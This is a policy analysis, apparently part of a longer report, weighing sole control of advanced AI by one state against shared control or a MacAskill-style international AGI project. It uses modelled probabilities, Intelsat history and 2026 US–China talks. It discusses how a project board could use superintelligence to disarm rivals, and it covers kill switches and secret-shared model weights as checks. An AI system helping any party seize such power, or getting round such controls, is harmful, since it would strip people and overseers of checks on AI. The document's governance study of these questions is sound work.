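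In an army of 100,000 people, some will probably refuse a terrible order even if most obey, but copies of one AI will tend to all refuse or all obey. Anyone who can retrain them can change whether they obey. Several independent institutions would therefore have to approve any change to the AI's rules, and they would need some way to enforce a veto against a government that ignored them.

National constitutions mainly protect citizens, so an AI that followed its country's law perfectly might still help the government exploit foreigners. To prevent this, the law would have to give foreigners enforceable rights, which a state has little reason to grant once it is dominant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if made before the intelligence explosion.

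### States that gave up power

Some governments have given up power or declined to use it. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to rule the world. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, though it would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In 1976, the parliament of Franco's dictatorship in Spain voted 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected parliament. In 1992, white South Africans voted by more than two to one to continue the negotiations that ended apartheid.

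These cases show that people in power sometimes choose to share it. But Spain's leaders faced strikes and wanted closer ties with democratic Europe, while South Africa faced sanctions and unrest. The United States had few bombs in the late 1940s and could not easily have conquered the Soviet Union. A state with sole control would face none of these constraints, so its restraint would have to come almost entirely from its own values and institutions.

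### Conduct that has to last

A benevolent government might not stay benevolent. Suppose that each year it has a 1 per cent chance of becoming abusive, through a coup, a bad successor or gradual corruption, and that the change is irreversible. The chance that it is still benevolent after *t* years is 0.99 to the power *t*, which is about 61 per cent after 50 years and 37 per cent after 100.

| Yearly chance of losing benevolent conduct | Still benevolent after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
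|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |

If the government also had an 80 per cent chance of being benevolent at the start, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would leave a 29 per cent chance that it was still benevolent after a century. That is half the break-even benevolence of 58 per cent in the invented case given earlier.

If a government started out benevolent and had a 1 per cent risk each year of ceasing to be so, it would be benevolent for an average of about 63 of the first 100 years, and people alive then would benefit. But if most people will live much later, expected welfare depends mainly on how the state behaves in the long run.

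The calculation is so discouraging because it assumes that the change is permanent. Countries today often lose good government and regain it. Eberhardt's main sample of 61 countries had 78 transitions to democracy and 42 reversals, and Thailand alone became a democracy four times. If an abusive government had a 4 per cent chance each year of becoming benevolent again, the chance of benevolent government would settle at 80 per cent instead of falling towards zero.

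Recoveries like these often depend on exiles, foreign pressure or soldiers who change sides, and a state with sole control might have removed all three. A ruler's death also gives opponents a chance, but one of the LessWrong commenters points out that a ruler with powerful AI might become immortal.

The yearly risk could also fall. If a government used its first ten years to build safeguards that eliminated the risk, it would have a 90 per cent chance of remaining benevolent permanently. But a government that turned abusive in year nine could use the same methods to make its own rule permanent.

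## What each arrangement yields when disaster is avoided

If humanity avoids alignment failure, misuse and catastrophic war, its welfare depends on how the people in control use the AI. In the formula, the value of that future is G if one benevolent state has control, and V if several states share it. G may fall well short of the best possible value, because even a benevolent government can be wrong about what is best for everyone. V depends on whether states with different goals can make deals.

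### A certain 60 or an expected 50

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical race between two movements to build AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means removing most of their habitats. Each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and imposing its values on the future. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

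The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Tomasik supposes that both sides would consider this deal 60 per cent as good as victory. Each would then prefer a guaranteed 60 to an expected 50, and their combined expected value would rise from 100 to 120.

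A benevolent state with sole control could impose the same compromise if it knew what each side cared about most. The example therefore shows that sharing can be better than gambling on whose values win, but not that V is higher than G.

Tomasik accepts that compromises reflect power, so a side with little chance of winning a fight gets little from a deal. People with no power get only what some power-holder wants for them. This matters for V, which gives them the same weight as everyone else.

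Some parties would also rather gamble on getting everything than share. If the value of resources to a group rises with the square of their amount, half the resources are worth only a quarter as much to it as all of them, while a 50 per cent chance of getting everything is worth half as much. Tomasik thinks such groups are rare. Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle, because people offered money to give up a holy place often become less willing to compromise. They may still accept something else they hold sacred in exchange.

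Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* compares them to insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning has struck the house. The United States and China could each promise the other a share of the benefits if it won, but the commitment problem would remain because the deal would depend on the winner keeping its promise.

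### Trade between moral views

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, extends the argument to the distant future. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilisation, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups can sometimes also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and the other mainly wisdom, they might create a society whose members were blissful and wise.

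Groups with similar aims can have less to trade than groups with different ones. Two people who each want everyone to worship their own god will find it hard to compromise, though either could make a deal with an environmentalist. Two governments that want to dominate the same region have the same problem, even if they agree on much else.

Several states might also pay together for things that none would pay for alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Suppose each of five equally rich states values a dollar spent on world poverty as much as 30 cents spent on its own citizens. None will pay alone. But if they all agree to match one another, each dollar a state gives puts five dollars towards ending poverty, which it values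 at $1.50. With only two states, each dollar given puts in two dollars, which the giver values at only 60 cents, so neither would agree to match the other.

Each state would still prefer the others to pay, and if nobody can enforce an agreement, shared control can fund less of a common good than sole control. Forethought's formulas show this if returns diminish in a particular way. Let each state's satisfaction be the square root of what it spends on itself plus half the square root of total spending on the common good. The share of all resources that goes to the common good is then:

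| Who decides | Share spent on the common good |
|---|---|
| One state | 20% |
| Five equal states without an agreement | 5% |
| Five equal states with a binding agreement | 56% |

The single state spends more on the common good than five uncoordinated states do because it soon has so much that spending more on itself brings little satisfaction. This holds only if it cares about the common good at all.

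The benefit of agreement also depends on people's preferences. Forethought notes that people today tend to give away a fixed fraction of their money however much good each dollar would do. If states behaved like that, neither sharing control nor reaching an agreement would change the total given away. Forethought thinks a government with the power to tax is the most reliable way to fund common goods. A joint project might have something like that power over its members, but a balance of powers would not.

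### Threats

Shared control also allows states to threaten each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who cares a great deal. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob may be worse off than if Alice had never existed.

In Tomasik's example, the compromise was worth 10 more to each side than fighting. Suppose a threat, if carried out, would leave the victim with −400 instead of 60. The victim would lose 460, so a chance of just over 2 per cent of this happening would cancel the whole gain from compromise. Terrible outcomes might take far fewer resources to create than good ones. If so, using a small amount of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the value of the future.

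Even threats that nobody carries out can lower V. Scrupulous states are less likely to make them, so resources would tend to move to unscrupulous ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that states could agree on a legal system that reliably prevented this. They also say there is little public research on threats, partly because writing about the subject might encourage people to make them.

Sole control removes threats between states, though not the abuse already counted in T.

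### Mistakes, stagnation and delay

A benevolent ruler might never find out that a policy was failing. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that someone who seized the world alone might be surrounded by yes-men who depended on him completely. According to the paper, most of the benefit of being challenged by equals would probably come from increasing the number of power-holders from one to between ten and a hundred, as long as they disagree and talk to each other.

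Independent states can also preserve knowledge that one of them rejects. In 1948 the Soviet Union in effect banned genetics in favour of the mistaken theories of Trofim Lysenko. Scientists elsewhere kept studying genetics, and Soviet biologists could learn from them when Lysenko lost his influence in the 1960s. If a single world government had imposed the same ban, the research might have stopped everywhere.

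Correcting moral mistakes may also require outsiders. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) describes an argument by Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits when some people develop unusual moral views. Most of these views will be wrong, but a few may be advances, as the first abolitionists' views were. A benevolent state could protect such people, but it would have to tolerate criticism of policies it believed were best for everyone.

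Competition might also make AI more useful to ordinary people. In a textbook model where suppliers have equal costs and demand is a straight line, users get 25 per cent of the possible gains from trade if there is one supplier, 44 per cent if there are two and 69 per cent if there are five. But users benefit from being able to switch suppliers, and shared control doesn't guarantee that they can. Five states could each force their citizens to use a single national system, while a state with sole control could let many companies compete.

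Large institutions often become too cautious. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that the ethics boards that review research on people have gradually expanded their role and held back progress, and that a single organisation in charge of AI could stagnate in the same way.

The chance that a useful new technology is approved depends on who can block it. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 50 per cent chance of approving it. Under sole control, the chance of approval is 50 per cent. In a balance of powers, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one government approves the technology, and the others can copy it if it works. In a joint project where every member has a veto, the chance of approval is 3 per cent. Even if each member is 90 per cent likely to approve, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent.

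The same figures apply to harmful technologies that look attractive. Under a balance of powers, at least one government will almost certainly be willing to try one, whereas a joint project with vetoes will usually block it. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* has a similar worry that two separate systems might learn from each other and trade, but might also fight, make threats or waste resources in a rush to settle space. The commenter would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligence together.

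### How many power-holders are best

Forethought has a simple model of how the number of power-holders affects the very long-run future. It divides them into three types:

- **Bodhisattvas**, named after Buddhist figures who work for the good of all beings, have the correct values and want to use as many resources as possible to promote them.
- **Rivals** want just as many resources for something incompatible.
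- **Easygoers** are satisfied with a good life in our part of the universe and care little about distant galaxies.

After an intelligence explosion, the power-holders buy space at auction. Easygoers bid for nearby resources, which leaves the rest to bodhisattvas and rivals. If there are B bodhisattvas and R_v rivals, all equally rich, the share of possible value that humanity achieves is

B/(R_v + B)

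Let *N* be the number of power-holders, *p* the probability that any one of them is a bodhisattva and *q* the probability that he or she is a rival. The chance that all *N* are easygoers is (1 − p − q)^N, and the model then gives the future a value of 0. Otherwise, each person who isn't an easygoer has a p/(p + q) chance of being a bodhisattva, so that is also the expected share that bodhisattvas control. The expected value is therefore

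p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

When few people hold power, adding another raises the chance that at least one of them is a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough that it almost certainly includes a bodhisattva or a rival, adding more people makes the share less variable but doesn't raise its average.

Forethought also considers "destroyers", who would wipe out everything of value if they could. One might trigger a physical catastrophe that spread across the universe, or threaten to do so and then carry out the threat. The chance of survival in the formula doesn't account for deliberate destruction by power-holders, except in war, so we have to count this danger as a reduction in V.

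If each power-holder has a probability *d* of being a destroyer, and one is enough to reduce the value to 0, the expected value becomes

p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)^N − (1 − p − q − d)^N]

The table sets *p* and *q* at 1 in 10,000. The last column adds destroyers at a rate of 1 in 100,000, within the range Forethought guesses.

| Power-holders | Expected value without destroyers | With destroyers |
|---|---|---|
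| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

With destroyers at this rate, the best number of power-holders is about 15,000. Forethought averages over a range of rates and gets about 10,000. It thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much, because other power-holders could anticipate the danger and demand safeguards. Without destroyers, it expects adding power-holders to bring benefits up to about a million. The models therefore suggest that between 10,000 and a million would be best, but Forethought thinks the true number is higher because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

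### How much the model depends on its assumptions

The benefit of having more power-holders comes entirely from the easygoers, who leave distant resources to others. If everyone were either a bodhisattva or a rival, the expected value would be p/(p + q) whether the universe went to one randomly chosen ruler or was divided among a million, though a single ruler would be all good or all bad.

The two arrangements have equal expected value only because the model assumes that value rises in proportion to resources. Diminishing returns would strengthen the case for sharing. For example, if value rose with the square root of the share that bodhisattvas control, and half of the power-holders were bodhisattvas and half were rivals, rule by one power-holder chosen at random would have an expected value of 0.5, while a guaranteed half share would be worth about 0.71.

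The rates of bodhisattvas and rivals matter even more, and they are guesses. Forethought multiplies rough estimates for commitment to doing good, sound reflection and the right moral starting point, and gets a range from 1 bodhisattva in 4 people to 1 in a million. If bodhisattvas and rivals were both 1 in 4, ten power-holders would be plenty. If both were 1 in a million, even a million power-holders would raise the expected value to only 43 per cent. If rivals were a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, no number of power-holders would raise it above about 1 per cent.

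In the model, power-holders are also picked at random from all of humanity. But the members of a junta usually know each other, share a background and owe their positions to the same leader. If a thousand of them all had the leader's values, they would count as one person in the model, and the expected value would be 0.01 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

### Why counting states is misleading

Suppose five autocracies share control and 20 people in each make the decisions. With these 100 power-holders and no destroyers, the expected value is about 1 per cent at the rates used in the table. Sole control by a democracy with 200 million voters would have an expected value of 50 per cent, so under the model it would be much better than control shared by the five autocracies.

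The comparison exaggerates the democracy's advantage, because each voter has only a tiny share in deciding how the state uses AI. If 1,000 politicians and officials make the real decisions, the democracy's figure falls to 9 per cent. A majority could also ban something that a minority valued highly, which would prevent the trades that make moral diversity useful. Citizens of one country also probably have more similar values than people chosen from the whole world.

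Adding a state can make the group in power more diverse even if it adds few people, because the state's leaders may have grown up with a different religion or political tradition. Five autocrats from different backgrounds might challenge each other more effectively than fifty ministers from the same party. But if each autocrat would rather imprison critics than listen to them, their disagreements may do little to correct anyone's mistakes.

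### The welfare of living people

The percentages in the model can't serve as values of G or V for people alive today. In the model, a single power-holder has a 99.98 per cent chance of being an easygoer, and that future has a value of 0. Yet he might make everyone on Earth healthy, rich and free, which living people would consider wonderful even if nobody ever used the distant galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with very different moral views agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. They expect this agreement to break down once technology lets each group pursue its own idea of a perfect life. But for someone who is ill or poor, most of the benefit would come long before then. Compared with a near-perfect cosmic future, a future that is good for living people therefore depends less on having many kinds of power-holder and more on whether those in power care about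 everyone else.

Duplicated effort also matters less for living people. Suppose transformative AI makes everyone a hundred times richer, but a balance of powers wastes a tenth of that wealth on rival datacentres and weapons. If value is proportional to resources, 10 per cent of the value is lost. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount. On that assumption, people would lose only about 2 per cent of the welfare they gain from growth.

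A delay of a few years is trivial over the life of a galaxy, but about 60 million people die every year. If transformative AI could prevent a third of those deaths and the partners in a joint project spent five years arguing over how to use it, about 100 million people would die who could have been saved.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He finds that people alive today should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe to get the benefits of superintelligence sooner. He also cautions against fixating on the numbers and says the paper leaves out other important considerations. A delay that made AI safer would lower V but raise the chance of survival.

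Freedom is harder to measure. A benevolent state with sole control could let communities live by different rules, but they would always need its permission to do so.

For living people, G depends mainly on whether a benevolent state makes lasting mistakes, and V depends mainly on whether the powers cooperate. Let 1 be the value of a world where everyone is healthy, prosperous and free. Suppose a benevolent state has a 20 per cent chance of making a serious, uncorrected mistake that halves this value. G is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

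The table gives equally invented figures for shared control.

| What happens under shared control | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The powers cooperate and most people live well | 50% | 0.95 |
| They can't agree on much, and some govern badly | 40% | 0.6 |
| Threats and exploitation are common | 10% | 0.1 |

These values give a V of about 0.73. If the chance of cooperation were 80 per cent and the chance of disagreement 10 per cent, V would rise to 0.83. If a benevolent state were also twice as likely to make a lasting mistake, G would fall to 0.8. Shared control would then be better than control by a state that was certain to be benevolent, provided the chances of survival were equal.

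## One project governed by several states

A joint project might avoid both a race between states and rule by one unchecked state. Its members have no reason to race each other because they share what it produces, and if the voting rules work, no member can command the AI alone. Ending the race raises S_S, the chance of avoiding catastrophe under shared control, and the checks between members raise V, the value of the future that follows.

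Joint governance does not guarantee either benefit. A project that leaves out a major power may still be in a race with it, and a member that holds most of the votes may effectively have sole control.

### How a project could become a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, January 2026), MacAskill argues for taking the design of such a project seriously. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whose instructions it will follow. The obvious choice is a written constitution, with the project's governing board having the last word when the text is unclear or needs changing. The board would then control the AGI and any systems the AGI helped to build.

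If an intelligence explosion quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board would decide whether to give this power away, for example by publishing the model.

MacAskill thinks a private company is the least likely to get this far, because its own government can watch it and take it over. Other countries would find it harder to use threats to restrain a coalition than a single government, because the coalition would be stronger, could include every country that makes essential chip equipment, and would leave fewer rivals outside.

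A coalition may check its own members well and still be better able than any single state to impose its will on everyone else. This is a problem for anyone who supports a joint project in order to limit power.

### Six features and the reasons for them

MacAskill wants governments to lead the project, because corporate boards were never designed to hold political power. A company's chief executive or largest shareholders would probably control its AGI. A government that stepped in late would do so in a hurry and without allies. Government leadership should raise V if the governments are accountable. However, MacAskill acknowledges that governments may be worse than companies at preventing an alignment failure, which could lower S_S.

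He also wants several governments to share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian the others can resist. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a version of the note with readers' comments, gives a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance that they all want to is 0.2 to the power *n*, or 20 per cent for one leader and 0.16 per cent for four.

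The members should be democracies. MacAskill thinks the United States would refuse to join a global democracy and might proceed alone if others pushed for one. He also expects democracies to be more willing than authoritarian governments to reflect on moral questions and to compromise, which would raise V.

The arrangement should be temporary, because nobody knows how to design a world government and AGI might help design a better one. Making it temporary would raise V by making early mistakes easier to correct, provided the members are still willing to renegotiate.

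Countries' votes should be weighted, and the weights should be fixed. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If the weights changed with population, a country could gain power by creating digital citizens or raising children in artificial wombs. Fixed weights remove that incentive, though MacAskill notes that they could become very unrepresentative. A commenter adds that the incentive to grow would also exist inside each democracy, where the fastest-growing faction could win national elections.

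Finally, countries outside the project should receive large benefits and believable guarantees of their sovereignty. This could raise S_S by giving them less reason to steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. It could also raise V, because most of humanity may live in those countries.

MacAskill claims only that the chance of a project becoming a world government makes these features more attractive. He has also grown more doubtful about having an international project at all. He now thinks an intelligence explosion is more likely to be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. He also worries that an international project could be bureaucratic, make poor decisions, and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

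### What the votes would check

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty by MacAskill that shows how these principles might work. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would get 52 per cent of the votes.

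Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For these decisions, *n* in the model of autocracy is 1, and the risk is still 20 per cent. Major decisions, such as which limits to put in the AI's constitution and when to deploy a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. An American president would need the agreement of five other founders, which lowers the risk to 0.006 per cent if the six leaders' motives are independent.

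The condition about founders appears in MacAskill's summary but not in his draft treaty, and it could be crucial. Under the treaty, the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent of the shares, and 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing. Other countries and companies can buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies get no votes. If companies bought all 23 per cent and only voting shares counted towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 per cent that carried votes, or 67.5 per cent of the vote, enough to make every major decision alone.

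Leaders' motives aren't independent either. The commenter who raised the problem of growing factions also argues that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so one movement might win power in several member countries. If this had a 5 per cent chance of happening in four countries at once, the risk of autocracy would be at least 5 per cent, about thirty times the model's estimate for four leaders.

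MacAskill acknowledges that his voting shares underrepresent most of humanity but thinks they may be the best the United States would accept. The American majority therefore makes a joint project more likely, but probably lowers V if the project goes ahead.

### One ruler, 100 million people or 8 billion

MacAskill argues that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies matters much more than then including everyone else. Going from one person to 100 million is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more.

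His claim is about the diversity of moral views, and the model of power-holders described earlier partly supports it. In the main example, without destroyers, expected value levels off at about 100,000 power-holders, so going from 100 million to 8 billion adds nothing. But going from 100,000 to 100 million adds nothing either, so orders of magnitude are a poor measure even of useful diversity. The model also assumes that power-holders are a random sample of humanity, and a coalition's voters would not be. A moral view that is common in Nigeria but almost unknown in the founding countries could be missing from the project no matter how many Germans and Canadians had a vote.

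Counting orders of magnitude is even less informative about the welfare of those left out. Suppose a person with a say has a life worth 1, and a person under a single ruler has one worth 0.2. The table shows average welfare if a coalition representing 100 million people treats outsiders as badly as the ruler would (0.2) or much better (0.8).

| Who has a say | Coalition neglects outsiders | Coalition treats outsiders well |
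|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 million people | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| 8 billion people | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the coalition neglects outsiders, almost all the benefit comes from including the other 7.9 billion people, but if it treats them well, three-quarters of the benefit comes from replacing the single ruler. MacAskill's claim can therefore hold for welfare too, but only if people with power are reasonably kind to people without it. The bottom row is optimistic, because majorities can mistreat minorities even when everyone has a vote.

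His treaty reserves 10 per cent of the profits for outsiders. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, or 9 per cent of humanity, and would own 67 per cent of the project. If the project made $100 trillion a year and everyone else received only that 10 per cent, they would get about $1,300 each. That would transform the lives of the poorest, but people in the founding countries would get $88,000 each.

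The treaty also includes a promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty, which raises the commitment problem again. The promise would be more believable if the founders wrote it into the AI's constitution and made removing it a major decision.

### Whether to include China

China has about 1.4 billion people, and a project that excluded it would leave the most dangerous race in place. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, merging four of five teams can cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 per cent, but the risk that comes from racing disappears only if the fifth joins too. A large coalition without China might be far enough ahead to be careful, but its lead would also give China more reason to fear domination and consider war.

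The main argument against including China is that its government would help decide what the AI is allowed to do. How much this matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose four democracies each have a 20 per cent chance of an authoritarian leader, and a fifth member is certain to have one. If all members must agree before the project can become an autocracy, adding the fifth member leaves the chance at 0.16 per cent. If a simple majority is enough, adding the fifth member raises the chance from about 3 per cent to 18 per cent.

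Even those figures are based on the assumption that authoritarian leaders want the same thing. Xi Jinping would presumably oppose an attempt by an American president to rule the world. A more realistic danger is that authoritarian members would agree not to interfere in how each treats its own people, which would lower V without making anyone a world dictator.

MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey is weak evidence about China, which it didn't include, and someone who likes strong leaders at home may not want a foreign one.

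If including China raised S_S from 0.70 to 0.80, expected welfare would rise as long as V fell by less than an eighth. Someone who thinks that excluding China barely affects the risk of war, or that Chinese influence would badly damage the AI's constitution, would conclude that including China lowers expected welfare.

MacAskill proposes inviting China as a non-founding member, as a compromise. China could buy shares and vote, but it would have none of the founders' special powers and would have to seek permission before training any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. To the Chinese government, this could look much like sole American control, with China receiving a share of the profits.

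### Deadlock, theft and seizure

When members can't agree, the result depends on what happens by default. If deploying a new model requires a large majority, a deadlock keeps the model switched off. That raises S_S if the model is dangerous and lowers V if it would have saved lives. If stopping a model requires a large majority, a deadlock leaves a dangerous system running.

The leaders of all the founding countries would therefore have access to kill switches for the project's datacentres. These would help only if nobody could disable them first, and half the computing power would be in the United States, where the government could send in soldiers to do so. A government could also shut the project down by mistake or to extract concessions. If each of nine governments had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of doing this, there would be a 17 per cent chance each year that at least one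 did.

MacAskill suspects the United States would reject these switches. He describes an alternative in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. But if the other founders did this in response to an American takeover, the American chips would still work.

To prevent theft, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a piece. The founders could use a method called secret sharing to require any six of the nine pieces to rebuild the weights, so a spy who stole five would learn nothing. This makes a stored model much safer than one that each state keeps separately. But the project has to assemble the weights in a datacentre to run the model, and a thief might target them there. Secret sharing should still raise S_S by reducing misuse, as long as those datacentres are well guarded.

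A monopoly on development would let the project slow down. MacAskill thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. But if excluded states kept developing AI secretly, the members might decide that pausing was too risky. The ban on large training runs therefore has to cover outsiders too, and the project would need a way to detect secret runs.

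### Intelsat

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The United States had the technology to build the system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose a joint venture to win support in developing countries during the Cold War and to avoid a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T.

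The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in 1964. Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and new members could never reduce its share below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the American votes plus 8.5 per cent were enough, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

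Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began that year, and the agreement took effect in 1973. The agreement capped the American vote at 40 per cent and took the management of the system away from an American company. The United States had accepted a temporary majority and then given it up, and MacAskill's design would require it to do so again.

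But everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could accept poor terms and wait for better ones. With transformative AI, the lead might grow. The United States now depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its chips, which gives other countries more bargaining power than they had over satellites. Once the United States had enough chips, it would have much less reason to give up its majority. This is a reason to settle the permanent terms early, even though AGI might later help the members write better ones.

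We can also learn little from Intelsat about a race with excluded states. The Soviet Union needed long-distance communications mostly within its own territory, and it didn't launch a rival system until 1971. Soviet leaders also didn't have to fear that Intelsat would disarm their country. Intelsat is therefore better evidence that states can share ownership of a valuable technology than that sharing would raise S_S.

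Intelsat's most useful rule for V may be that it had to charge every country the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too. A similar rule for AI would protect people with few votes by tying their terms to those of people with many. But such a rule might not last. Forethought cites the low prices as one reason rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001.

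### Prospects in late 2026

No government has proposed anything like MacAskill's project to its rivals. The United States and China have instead begun to talk about accidents and misuse. In May 2026 they agreed to hold a formal dialogue. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports that both were worried about terrorists and criminals using AI.

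After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

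Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed that AI should not take major military action autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

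These steps could raise S_S under a balance of powers. A government that can quickly ask whether a cyberattack was an accident is less likely to retaliate by mistake. But they don't give either state a share in the other's AI or slow that AI's development.

The leaders' public positions are also far apart. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi had said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Both quotations appear in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). After the summit, Trump said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). Bessent insisted the United States had to stay ahead, and in the same week his government tightened restrictions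 on China's access to chips.

Some American politicians want to go much further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A pause in the United States alone would not bind China, so stopping the race would require an international agreement.

A coalition of democracies would have its own disagreements. The Netherlands is a founding member in MacAskill's design because chipmakers have no substitute for the machines it makes. In November the Dutch foreign minister issued a joint statement with China supporting multilateral rules for military AI, and he opposed an American bill to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

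MacAskill thinks that allies could press the United States to share control by threatening to withhold such equipment or sell it to China. He expects these threats to become more plausible if governments believe an intelligence explosion is close, because states that feared total disempowerment would take much greater risks. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet. In that case, the best argument for a joint project may be that the countries would share the cost.

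## How the answer changes with the assumed probabilities

Break-even benevolence is b* = (R × V − T)/(G − T), which is about 0.58 in the invented case. That figure isn't very trustworthy, because all its inputs are made up. Changing the inputs one at a time is more useful, because it shows which assumptions the answer depends on.

Each row of this illustrative table changes one input and leaves the rest at G = 1, T = 0.1, V = 0.7, S_U = 0.85 and S_S = 0.75.

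| Change from the invented case | R | b* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Both arrangements are equally likely to avoid catastrophe | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| S_U falls to 0.70 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| S_S falls to 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Abusive rule is as bad as benevolent rule is good (T = −1) | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Abusive rule is tolerable for most people (T = 0.4) | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Shared control goes badly (V = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.38 |
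| Shared control goes very well (V = 0.9) | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Benevolent rulers make more mistakes (G = 0.8) | 0.88 | 0.74 |

S_U might fall to 0.70 if the state had raced for control and still relied on AI it had trained in a hurry. S_S might fall to 0.50 if rival states kept racing each other for decades. This second change is large, because shared control would then be as likely as not to end in catastrophe, but b* would still be 0.35. If abusive rule is also as bad as T = −1, b* rises back to 0.71.

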